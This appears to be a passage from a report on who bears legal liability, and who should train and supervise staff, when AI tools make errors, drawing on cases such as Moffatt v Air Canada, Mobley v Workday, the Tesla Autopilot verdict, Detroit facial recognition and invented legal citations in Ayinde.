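The organisation that directs the member of staff usually pays first. It may then try to recover the money from the developer or a contractor, but liability caps in most software contracts limit how much it gets back. New EU rules, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, will give people injured by faulty software a strong claim against its developer. The rules do not cover purely financial loss, which is the usual harm from a wrong benefits decision.

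### Tracing one wrong decision

Suppose Tomas, who drives a forklift at the warehouse, is paid twice in October, so the benefits tool flags his claim. Ana, the agency reviewer, is still clearing 200 claims a day without checking payslips, on the team leader's orders, and she stops his housing support of €600 a month. Tomas appeals and wins after three months, and the office pays him the €1,800 it owed him. By then his landlord has charged him €150 in late fees and a short-term loan has cost him €100, so he is still €250 out of pocket.

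Suing Ana would achieve little, even though she is the easiest person to blame, because she has little money and some legal systems shield officials who decide benefit claims. In the late 1980s, England's Court of Appeal held in *Jones v Department of Employment* that an official who had wrongly refused a man unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, because he could appeal. In Germany, the state takes over the liability of an official who breaches an official duty, and can reclaim the money only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

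An employer that pays damages can sometimes recover the money from the employee at fault. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover from a lorry driver the damages it had paid to his father, a colleague he had injured. Insurers were behind the claim, and British insurers later agreed not to bring others like it unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

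*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for a wrong an employee commits in the course of work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Either the agency or the office could count as Ana's employer. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains the American test, under which an employee is someone whose manner and means of work the employer has the right to control, even if it rarely uses that right. The office sets Ana's caseload and procedure, so it would probably be liable for her mistakes under that test, although the agency pays her. English courts can hold both organisations liable if both had the right to control the worker.

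To hold the office vicariously liable, Tomas first has to prove that Ana was careless. If nobody had told her about the payday fault, a sensible reviewer might have made the same mistake, in which case the office would not be vicariously liable. Tomas would then need a direct claim against the office for *negligent training* or *negligent supervision*. He would have to show that the office owed him a duty, that it trained or supervised Ana carelessly, and that doing so properly would have saved his payment.

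A claimant must show that better training would have helped, which gives employers a defence. Experiments offer little evidence that short general courses on AI work, so an office could argue that Ana would have confirmed the flag anyway. That argument would be strong if Tomas complained only that she had never taken such a course, but it would be weak here because the payslip check takes a minute and the team leader told her to skip it. In many American states, an employer that accepts vicarious liability can also have the separate training claim dismissed, so the court never examines the training.

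Data protection law may give Tomas a better chance of recovering the €250. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation from an organisation for financial or other harm caused by its unlawful use of their data, unless the organisation proves that it was not in any way responsible. If Ana stopped the payment only because the tool flagged it, Tomas can argue that no person really made the decision and that the office breached Article 22. He would not have to show that a training course would have changed the outcome.

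The consultancy and the software company would be harder for Tomas to claim against. According to Blomfield, a solicitor, negligence claims in English law usually depend on whether the defendant took on responsibility for what it said and the claimant relied on it. Tomas has never heard of either company. They may have to pay the office something under their contracts, but Tomas will probably bear the €250 unless the office pays it.

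### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof that they were careless. The new text counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer.

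Suppose a hospital buys a tool that marks suspicious areas on scans. The developer knows that it misses tumours on images from one older type of scanner, but the instructions do not mention this. A radiologist accepts a clean result, and a patient's cancer goes untreated for a year. The patient can claim directly from the developer, despite having no contract with it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its instructions for use when they decide this. Leaving the older scanner out of the instructions could therefore help to make the tool defective. But adding a warning would not necessarily protect the developer. Under the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by "simply listing all conceivable side effects".

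Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The preamble gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. No court has yet decided whether this extends to a radiologist who trusts the tool too much, but the case looks similar, especially since the AI Act will require developers to account for automation bias in their designs.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, however, the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court presumes that the tool was defective if the developer refuses, or if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the AI Act's rules on medical devices apply in August 2028, leaving a known weakness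 out of the instructions could break such a rule.

If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available, but that defence fails if its own tests had found the defect.

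The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, for example by showing that the hospital had not trained its radiologists. The patient does not have to wait for that dispute to end, and a liability cap in the hospital's contract does not bind the patient. If the fault lay in a model the developer had rented from another firm, the patient could claim the full amount from either company.

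Training records may count against staff who are themselves injured. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, so if a worker hurt by a robot sues, the manufacturer could defend the claim by proving that the worker had practised the safe procedure and ignored it.

Using the tool badly does not by itself make the hospital liable under this directive, but the hospital would become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the tool outside the developer's control. The directive does not cover services as such, so a poor training course is not a defective product. A developer therefore takes a greater legal risk by failing to mention a fault in the manual than by failing to mention it in a training session, though a court might treat the course slides as part of how the company presented its product.

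The directive covers only some kinds of loss, and only losses suffered by individuals:

| Loss after a wrong output | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's untreated illness, including lost income | Yes |
| Medically recognised depression | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Deleted family photographs that cost money to restore | Yes |
| Tomas's late fees and loan costs | No, because they are purely financial |
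| A job lost through discrimination | No |
| A breach of privacy | No, but the GDPR may provide compensation |
| An employer's corrupted business records | No |
| The benefits office's cost of reopening claims | No |

Tomas might have a claim against the software company if his doctor diagnosed depression after three months without support. But he would have to persuade a court that a tool that misreads pay dates is unsafe, because the directive distinguishes unsafe products from ones that just work badly.

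The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 law continues to govern the benefits tool, which is already in use. A substantial modification, including one made through an update or the system's continued learning, could bring the tool under the new law. Baird (2026) reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law and that twelve other countries had draft laws. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts already differed on disclosure, non-material damage and the defence for undiscoverable defects.

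### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) never became law. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission published its formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. The European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, records that Parliament's internal market committee had already considered it premature and unnecessary.

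The proposal would have covered claims against deployers as well as developers. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that it aimed to force disclosure of technical documents and make fault easier to prove. According to Hogan Lovells, a claimant could have established a deployer's fault by proving that it had not followed the instructions for using or monitoring a high-risk system. The court could then have presumed a link between that fault and the system's output. Unlike the product rules, the proposal did not exclude financial loss, so it could have helped people like Tomas wherever national law allowed claims for such loss.

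The proposal's withdrawal therefore removed a consequence for employers that neglect supervision. But the proposal would have done less for cases like Ana's than its supporters sometimes suggest. Its preamble excluded damage caused by a person's assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that a claimant could trace such damage to a human decision in the ordinary way.

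Tomas could not have used the proposed rules if Ana had read the claim and misjudged it. If she had confirmed the flag without looking at the claim, he could have argued that the rules applied because there was no human assessment. The proposal would have treated careless oversight more strictly than careful oversight, but claimants would have had to prove which had taken place from records the employer held.

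### The airline chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the same site stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it carelessly gave false information that someone reasonably relied on. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

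No employee passed on the wrong answer, so the tribunal had no reason to consider training, and the company that built the chatbot was not a party. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it hard for the benefits office to blame its tool. The airline would hardly have been in a better position if an employee had read the same answer to Moffatt over the phone.

### Job applicants against Workday

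Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

US employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She let a claim of *disparate impact* proceed, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever anyone intended. That claim rested on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. She reasoned that, as the plaintiff, Mobley, described it, the software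 took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

An agent normally works under someone else's control. Chang argues that employers keep enough control over a vendor for it to count as their agent, even though they cannot see how its software reaches a score, because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. On this reasoning, a company that only stores CVs in a database would not be an agent.

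On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss the applicants' claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she considered an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable. She dismissed one new race claim and struck out the theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because she had not given the applicants permission to add either. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November Workday asked the court not to let the applicants sue as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

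No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated, or who had to train the recruiters who used them. Recruiters' competence may still become important evidence. Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process". This claim would be easier to defend if trained recruiters often disagreed with the software than if recruiters never opened the rejected files.

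Training recruiters would not give the employer a complete defence. National Law Review explains that an employer whose tool disadvantages a protected group must show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. Outsourcing the screening does not remove that burden.

A May 2026 ruling may make it harder to train recruiters well. A magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. A vendor that shares such results with customers risks losing that protection, so it has a reason to keep them from the recruiters who most need to know about any bias. Maatman and colleagues, who defend employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. An employer that wants test results for training should therefore ask the vendor, before buying, to include a separate set of results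 in the contract.

### The driver and Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

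In August 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, according to CBT News's figures for each claimant. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

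Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) asked the court to reverse the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) challenges the whole verdict. According to the brief, the claimants argued that the car should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, used a camera to check that they were watching the road, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber responds that these features were not standard in 2019, that extra braking can cause other crashes, and that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. It also argues that manufacturers need not warn people about obvious dangers.

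McGee was a private driver, so the case cannot settle what an employer must teach its staff. The jury found him mostly at fault, but it also held the manufacturer partly responsible for a design that did too little about his inattention. The office equivalent of the missing camera might be software that detects when a reviewer confirms a flag within two seconds. If the appeal court overturns the verdict, developers in Florida will have a stronger argument that the careless user should bear the loss.

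Under Florida law each party generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million. Under the new EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the injured people the full amount and would have to recover the driver's share from him. This rule helps claimants when the careless user cannot pay, as would usually be the case with a benefits reviewer.

### Control, knowledge or both?

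The argument for making the deployer pay is that it controls the work. It chose the tool, set the caseload and could have trained the staff. An injured person can also find it easily. Blomfield thinks English courts may well treat an AI system's output as the deploying firm's own, and he does not expect hurried human approval to protect the firm. He acknowledges that this approach may overstate how much control a business has over technology beyond its expertise.

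Mondaq argues that if the vendor controls the model, its updates and its testing, and so knows the system, the contract should reflect this instead of making the customer pay for everything. Vendors reply, as they do when defending liability caps, that they do not control how reviewers work. The Chamber of Commerce adds that making manufacturers pay for obvious human errors is an "innovation tax" that could keep safer products off the market.

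Two bills in the US Congress take opposite approaches to liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims over errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their systems to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how its model works and performs, and tell professionals about the model's known limits. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection. The bill would leave professionals to check the outputs. Its weakness is that they often miss errors, as the experiment with very experienced radiologists showed.

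The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would face the same liability if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. Failing to train reviewers is neither a substantial change nor intentional misuse, so a claimant would need another law to hold a deployer responsible for it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

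Sharing the loss in proportion to fault seems fairest, and the jury in the Tesla case divided it that way. But it is a slow way to recover €250, because Tomas would have to sue several organisations and explain to a court how a fraud model works. He should be able to claim the full amount from the office, which should then work out the shares with its suppliers.

Those shares should depend mainly on who knew about the fault. If the software company had told the office about the extra payday and the team leader still ordered Ana to skip the payslips, the office should bear the whole loss. If the company had hidden the fault, it should bear most of the loss, even if the office's supervision was poor. If neither knew, the company has the weaker excuse, because it could have found the fault by testing.

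These rules divide money, but organisations also have to assign blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. When the system fails, that person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A panel light suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signalled it to close. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

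Vicarious liability protects Ana's savings but not her job. The agency could drop her and the office could announce that it had retrained the remaining reviewers, without anyone fixing the fault or changing the target of 200 claims a day. A training record can make this easier, because the office can point to the day she learned the payslip check. That is another reason for the record to include her caseload and the team leader's instructions.

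### Can a penalty keep human oversight real?

Liability rules apply after the harm is done, but a customer would like to know before signing a contract whether the people behind an AI system can still do the work when the system fails. Certificates and staff lists do not prove this. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, models a supplier that backs its promise by agreeing to pay a set sum if the work fails.

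In the benefits example, this supplier could be the staffing agency, if it ran the whole review. On a €100,000 contract where the office can prove only half of the failures, the agency must pledge €200,000 to compensate the office fully on average. If the office checks the agency's work with a tool built on the same AI model, it will miss some of the same errors. When that lowers the share of failures it can prove from 50% to 40%, the pledge must rise to €250,000. The pledge is worthless if the agency cannot pay it or a court will not enforce it.

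Courts in many countries refuse to enforce penalty clauses. The UK Supreme Court held in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015) that a clause is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. An English court might therefore enforce a pledge to pay 2.5 times the loss if it accepted that keeping capable people in reserve was a legitimate interest.

Bauer's argument is that this becomes circular. Customers pay for human backup only if a pledge can prove that it exists, and the pledge works only if courts enforce it. But courts will see an interest worth protecting only if customers are already paying for backup. The model expresses this with a formula. If everyone expects courts to enforce *m* times the actual loss, the multiple they go on to enforce is

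1 + λ × F(*m*)

where F(*m*) is the share of contracts in which a pledge of that size would work, and λ is the most that courts would add to plain compensation. Bauer's figures for England imply a λ of about 3.

Suppose people expect a multiple of 1.5 and pledges work in 10% of contracts at that level (the shares in this example are invented). Courts then enforce 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, less than people expected, so expectations fall. If people expect 2.5 and pledges work in 60% of contracts, courts enforce 2.8 and expectations rise. Bauer puts the dividing line for England at 1.77. Below it, the multiple falls to 1, which means courts award only compensation and pledges no longer prove anything.

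The supplier's ability to pay matters for the same reason. Insurers began excluding some generative AI risks in January 2026. In Bauer's simulation, a deep and lasting loss of cover pushes the multiple below the line within three periods. Thirty periods after cover returns, the multiple is still at 1. Losing cover for a single period has no lasting effect in the simulation.

The model is a warning about how such clauses could fail, not a forecast. A computer has checked its core logic, but not whether judges behave as it assumes. Bauer set its figures from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has accepted human backup as a legitimate interest.

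In England the penalty rule applies only to sums that become due when someone breaks a contract, so a simpler contract could make the price itself depend on how well the agency's reviewers work without the tool. The benefits office could pay a basic monthly fee and add 20% in each month when the reviewers pass a test on planted claims with the tool switched off. The agency would then have a reason to keep its reviewers in practice, and the office would not need a court to enforce a penalty.

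## What has happened where training or supervision was missing?

Failures of training and supervision have harmed people or misled courts in policing, social work, car testing and law. The case records help establish who knew the system's limits, who was supposed to train the staff, who supervised them, and what changed afterwards. They cannot show how often training works, because most of the cases came to light only after something had gone wrong, and an error that a trained reviewer catches in time usually leaves nothing for a court or an investigator to examine.

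### Facial recognition in US policing

Facial recognition software compares a photo, such as a still from a shop's security camera, with a large collection of other photos and returns possible matches. Seven law enforcement agencies began using facial recognition services run by companies and non-profit organisations without requiring staff to take any training in them, according to *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some of the services search billions of photos.

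By April 2023, only two of seven federal law enforcement agencies, Homeland Security Investigations and the US Marshals Service, required training in facial recognition. The other five, which included the FBI and the Secret Service, had together run more than 60,000 searches, according to *Training Gaps in Facial Recognition Tech Leaves Federal Agents Vulnerable*, a FEDagent article for federal law enforcement staff. Some agencies also had no policy on protecting civil rights when using the technology. GAO officials still cited the April 2023 count in their March 2024 testimony, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

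Some agents may have taken a course voluntarily, and the number of searches doesn't show how many pointed to the wrong person. But an agency that doesn't require training has little way of knowing which agents understand what a match means.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly flagged him as a shoplifting suspect. His lawsuit alleged that the detective obtained the warrant by leaving facts out of the application. It also alleged that the city had no policy on police use of facial recognition and failed to train officers in the dangers of misusing it, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that, according to the police department, general technology policies guided its officers at the time. A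 general policy is unlikely to cover how much weight a detective should give a match.

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The settlement states that it is not an admission of liability, so no court has decided that a lack of training caused the arrest (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*).

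According to the ACLU of Michigan, the settlement requires Detroit to train officers in the risks of facial recognition, including its higher error rate for people of colour. The training programme must run for four years (Acker and O'Hara, 2023, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). The city must also audit every case since February 2017 in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant. Police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used it as evidence. The federal court can enforce these terms until June 2028.

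The settlement also limits what officers may do with a match. They may not arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up, and they may not hold a line-up without independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The software picks out people who look like the person in the picture, so a witness who then sees a lookalike's photo may well choose it too. The line-up rule guards against treating that choice as independent confirmation of the match.

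Training could explain this to officers, but the rule also stops those who have forgotten what they were taught. Detroit adopted the rules and the training at the same time, so it will be hard to tell from its arrest figures how much the training helped.

### Transcription tools in British social work

The AI transcription tools that social workers use do not take a draft any further until a worker has signed it off, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that works on care law. Parker described an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 councils in England and Scotland. It found that some workers under severe time pressure skimmed a draft and pasted it into the case file.

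Social workers caught some invented reports of suicidal thoughts, but other errors got through. In Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one interviewee described children's files that contained wrong names or talk about somebody's cat because nobody had proofread the drafts properly.

Parker notes that councils had no detailed information on how the tools they had bought compared on accuracy or bias. The tools made mistakes with some accents and dialects, so a tool that did well in a developer's tests could do worse in a particular town.

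Some social workers felt they had received too little training to benefit from the tools. Some saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main risk was forgetting to press record, so they had probably not all had the same training. Some councils banned the tools from legally required assessments and others encouraged their use there. In many places, front-line staff had to decide for themselves when using a tool was acceptable.

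Even so, the researchers warned that social workers, who took full responsibility for the output, could face professional or legal consequences for errors that began in the software. Councils judged the tools mainly by how much time they saved. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one, but the second visit could easily use up the time they needed to check the output carefully.

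The institute recommended training social workers and managers in the specific risks of these tools, such as invented content, bias and problems with consent, because general digital skills are not enough. It also called for accountability that extends beyond the individual worker. Including managers makes sense because they decide how many visits a social worker must fit into a day.

Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland made training compulsory for 1,100 social work staff but left use of its AI transcription tool optional, and about 300 now use it regularly. Its director of social work, Stephen Morgan, explained the approach in CELCIS's children's care webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Staff in the pilot reported saving up to nine hours a week on paperwork, and Morgan did not give them more cases to fill the time. Staff must edit every draft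 before it goes into the official record, and line managers then check the records.

This is more careful than much of what the researchers found elsewhere, but Morgan gave no error rates in the talk. Managers checking a record of a visit they did not attend can notice that it reads as if software wrote it, but they cannot tell from the text that the child never said one of the sentences in it. The social worker can catch that kind of error if they check the draft while they still remember the conversation.

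Morgan also compared the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. A typist may mishear a word but doesn't decide which parts of an hour's conversation belong in a summary. Staff who think of the tool this way may check for misheard words and miss a distorted summary.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber built its own self-driving system, installed it in a modified Volvo, and employed the operator who sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The people who knew the system and the person who supervised it on the road therefore worked for the same company. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*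 (2019).

The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

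In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, a specialist in human error, objects to the board naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributing factor. Green points out that the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble, and he considers the loss of vigilance that followed inevitable. He thinks the board described this correctly, and he finds its conclusion inexplicable. In his view, a term like "automation complacency" places the fault in the person's mind.

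Green is right that nobody can watch a reliable machine indefinitely with full attention, and that a course would not change this. But the operator was looking at her phone throughout the trip, which is more than a lapse after a long quiet spell. The stronger criticism of Uber is that it should have expected its operators' attention to drift and checked for it. The benefits office could check for this in its log, which would show if a reviewer was confirming flags faster and faster.

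Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber, but a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The safety board issued recommendations to prevent similar crashes but cannot enforce them.

### Invented citations in the English courts

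Language models sometimes invent court cases, with names and reference numbers. In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* (2025), usually called *Ayinde*, two judges of the English High Court considered what should happen to lawyers who had put invented cases before a court.

The first case concerned a man seeking emergency housing. His barrister was a pupil, still in the practical stage of her training. Her written argument cited five decisions that do not exist and misstated the law. She denied using AI to research or write it. The judges thought she had either deliberately invented the cases or used AI and falsely denied it, so AI was a likely but unproven source.

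The pupil told the court that she had received little formal supervision in her first six months and none after that, and that nobody had checked her written work. Her chambers, the group of barristers where she was training, disputed this. The law centre that hired her did not check barristers' citations because it relied on them as specialists, although she was still a trainee. When the council's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find the cases, the pupil drafted a reply and asked someone at the law centre to review it because she was still learning. The solicitor approved it with one instruction, to change "me" and "I" to "we".

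A judge had earlier ordered the pupil and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The High Court judges found grounds to begin contempt proceedings against the pupil but chose not to. One reason was that they could not examine the role of the people who had trained her, signed off her pupillage and given her the work in a case against her alone. They referred her to her regulator and asked it to look into her supervision. They also referred the solicitor to his regulator, partly over what he had done to make sure she was competent.

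The judges found that the law centre's paralegal had done nothing wrong. She appeared to have written the reply to the council herself, and the earlier judge had no way of knowing otherwise. Internal emails and call notes, disclosed later, proved that she had passed on every question and followed the solicitor's instructions. An agency reviewer at the benefits office also has reason to want her instructions in writing, so that she can show she followed them.

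In the second case, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim against a bank relied on legal research by his client, who had used public AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

The judges confirmed that a lawyer must check AI research even when someone else did it, just as they must check a trainee's work. They listed the guidance that professional bodies had published since 2023 and concluded that guidance alone was insufficient. They required heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and meets their obligations when using AI. In future cases of this kind, lawyers can expect the court to ask whether their leaders have done so.

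The court did not say which measures would be enough, and left it to the professional bodies to consider further steps. So a managing partner could still believe that buying everyone a course would satisfy the court.

In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal ruled on two immigration solicitors. One firm said that a part-time trainee, working under supervision, had drafted the document with the false citations, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. The tribunal held that delegating the work to junior staff was no excuse. False citations have become so common that the claim form for judicial review now requires lawyers to sign a statement that the cases they cite exist, the Law Gazette reported.

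The new form is a good remedy because it makes one named person responsible for a check that anyone can do. The National Archives publishes judgments online, and the High Court judges said the pupil could have searched there. A social worker checking an AI summary has nothing as simple to compare it with.

### A law firm that had trained its lawyers

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, had trained its lawyers, but in April 2026 it apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion that contained incorrect citations, some of them made up by AI. The opposing lawyers had found the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

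Sullivan & Cromwell's letter to the judge said that its lawyers could not use generative AI until they had completed two compulsory modules, and that the firm tracked who had finished them. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the modules warned repeatedly about invented cases and inaccurate quotations, and taught lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Failing to verify an output was a breach of firm policy.

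The firm says the people who prepared the motion did not follow its policy. Mukunda (2026) writes in an opinion article, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, that a second review also failed. A second reviewer can easily assume that the first has already looked up the cases, especially at a firm where everyone has passed the same course.

Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm said it was considering whether to improve its training and review processes. The review processes seem the better place to start, because a third training module could hardly state the rule more plainly than the first two did. Someone who did not write the motion could open every cited case before filing and record having done so.

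One failure does not prove that the modules were useless, because nobody outside the firm knows how many invented cases its lawyers caught before filing. Mukunda reports that a database of similar incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, many of them from small firms and people representing themselves. The database counts only discovered failures, however. More people were probably using AI for legal work by the end of the year, and opposing lawyers had more reason to look for mistakes. Comparing the error rates of trained and untrained lawyers would require the number of AI-assisted filings and the number of failures in each group.

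### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who knew the system's limits | Who should have trained the staff | Who supervised | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit police | Officers had no specific guidance | The police department | A magistrate approved the warrant, allegedly without the full facts | Police arrested the wrong man | New rules on arrests and line-ups, training, and an audit, all enforceable in court |
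| British social work | Developers, in part; councils had little information | The councils | Managers, many of whom focused on time saved | Errors reached children's files | The institute made recommendations; councils still differ |
| Uber in Tempe | Uber | Uber | Uber, ineffectively | The operator was watching her phone and a pedestrian died | Safety recommendations; a conviction for the operator |
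| *Ayinde*, first matter | Published guidance covered them | The pupil's chambers | Disputed | Five invented cases went before a court | Referrals to regulators; courts will question leaders |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | The firm, which taught them | The firm | A second reviewer, who missed the errors | Invented citations went before a court | An apology; the firm is reconsidering its training and review |

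The last two rows show that not every failure comes from a lack of knowledge. Lawyers had been hearing since 2023 that AI invents cases, and the pupil in *Ayinde* said she knew that AI was not a reliable source, so repeating the warning would have added little. Social workers and police officers probably have more to gain from training, because their systems' errors are harder to recognise. A social worker needs to know that a fluent summary can be false, and a detective needs to know that a line-up cannot independently confirm the system's match.

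Who took the blame depended partly on the kind of case. The operator in the Tempe crash was punished in criminal proceedings, although the safety board had also criticised Uber's oversight. Williams sued the city of Detroit, so the settlement could change how the whole department works. The judges in *Ayinde* recognised that a case against one person may not address failures in supervision, and they declined to pursue the pupil for contempt. An employer's disciplinary case against a single reviewer would have the same limitation.

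Detroit's audit goes further than the other responses because it covers past cases where nobody may have complained. The benefits office should do the same when it learns about the payday fault. Families who appealed will already have their money back, so the office needs to reopen the claims of those who gave up.

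## Who retrains staff when the system changes or acts on its own?

Staff training goes out of date when the system changes. Suppose a bank teaches its loan officers that a scoring tool gives seasonal workers unfairly low scores. A new version fixes that fault but gives unfairly low scores to people who have recently moved house. Following their training, the officers still doubt the scores of seasonal workers and accept the scores of people who have moved.

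Staff may need retraining when a developer replaces the model or a contractor changes a setting. They need still more training if their employer swaps a tool that gives advice for an *agent*, an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The AI Act and the GSA contract clause require suppliers to disclose some changes, but neither expressly requires anyone to retrain the staff.

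### Planned changes under the AI Act

Under Article 13(3) of the AI Act, the instructions for use must list any changes to the system and its performance that the developer had planned by its first compliance assessment. They must also state the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates. If the developer of a credit-scoring tool plans to refit it every six months, the bank can learn this before buying the tool and schedule training for the same weeks.

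Unplanned changes are harder to handle. A software company that rents its model from another firm cannot list the model's retirement in its instructions before that firm announces it, and Article 13 sets no notice period. But the instructions have to be correct, so after switching models the company would have to replace the old model's accuracy figures and list of known weaknesses. The deployer would then have to follow the new instructions, including any new checks.

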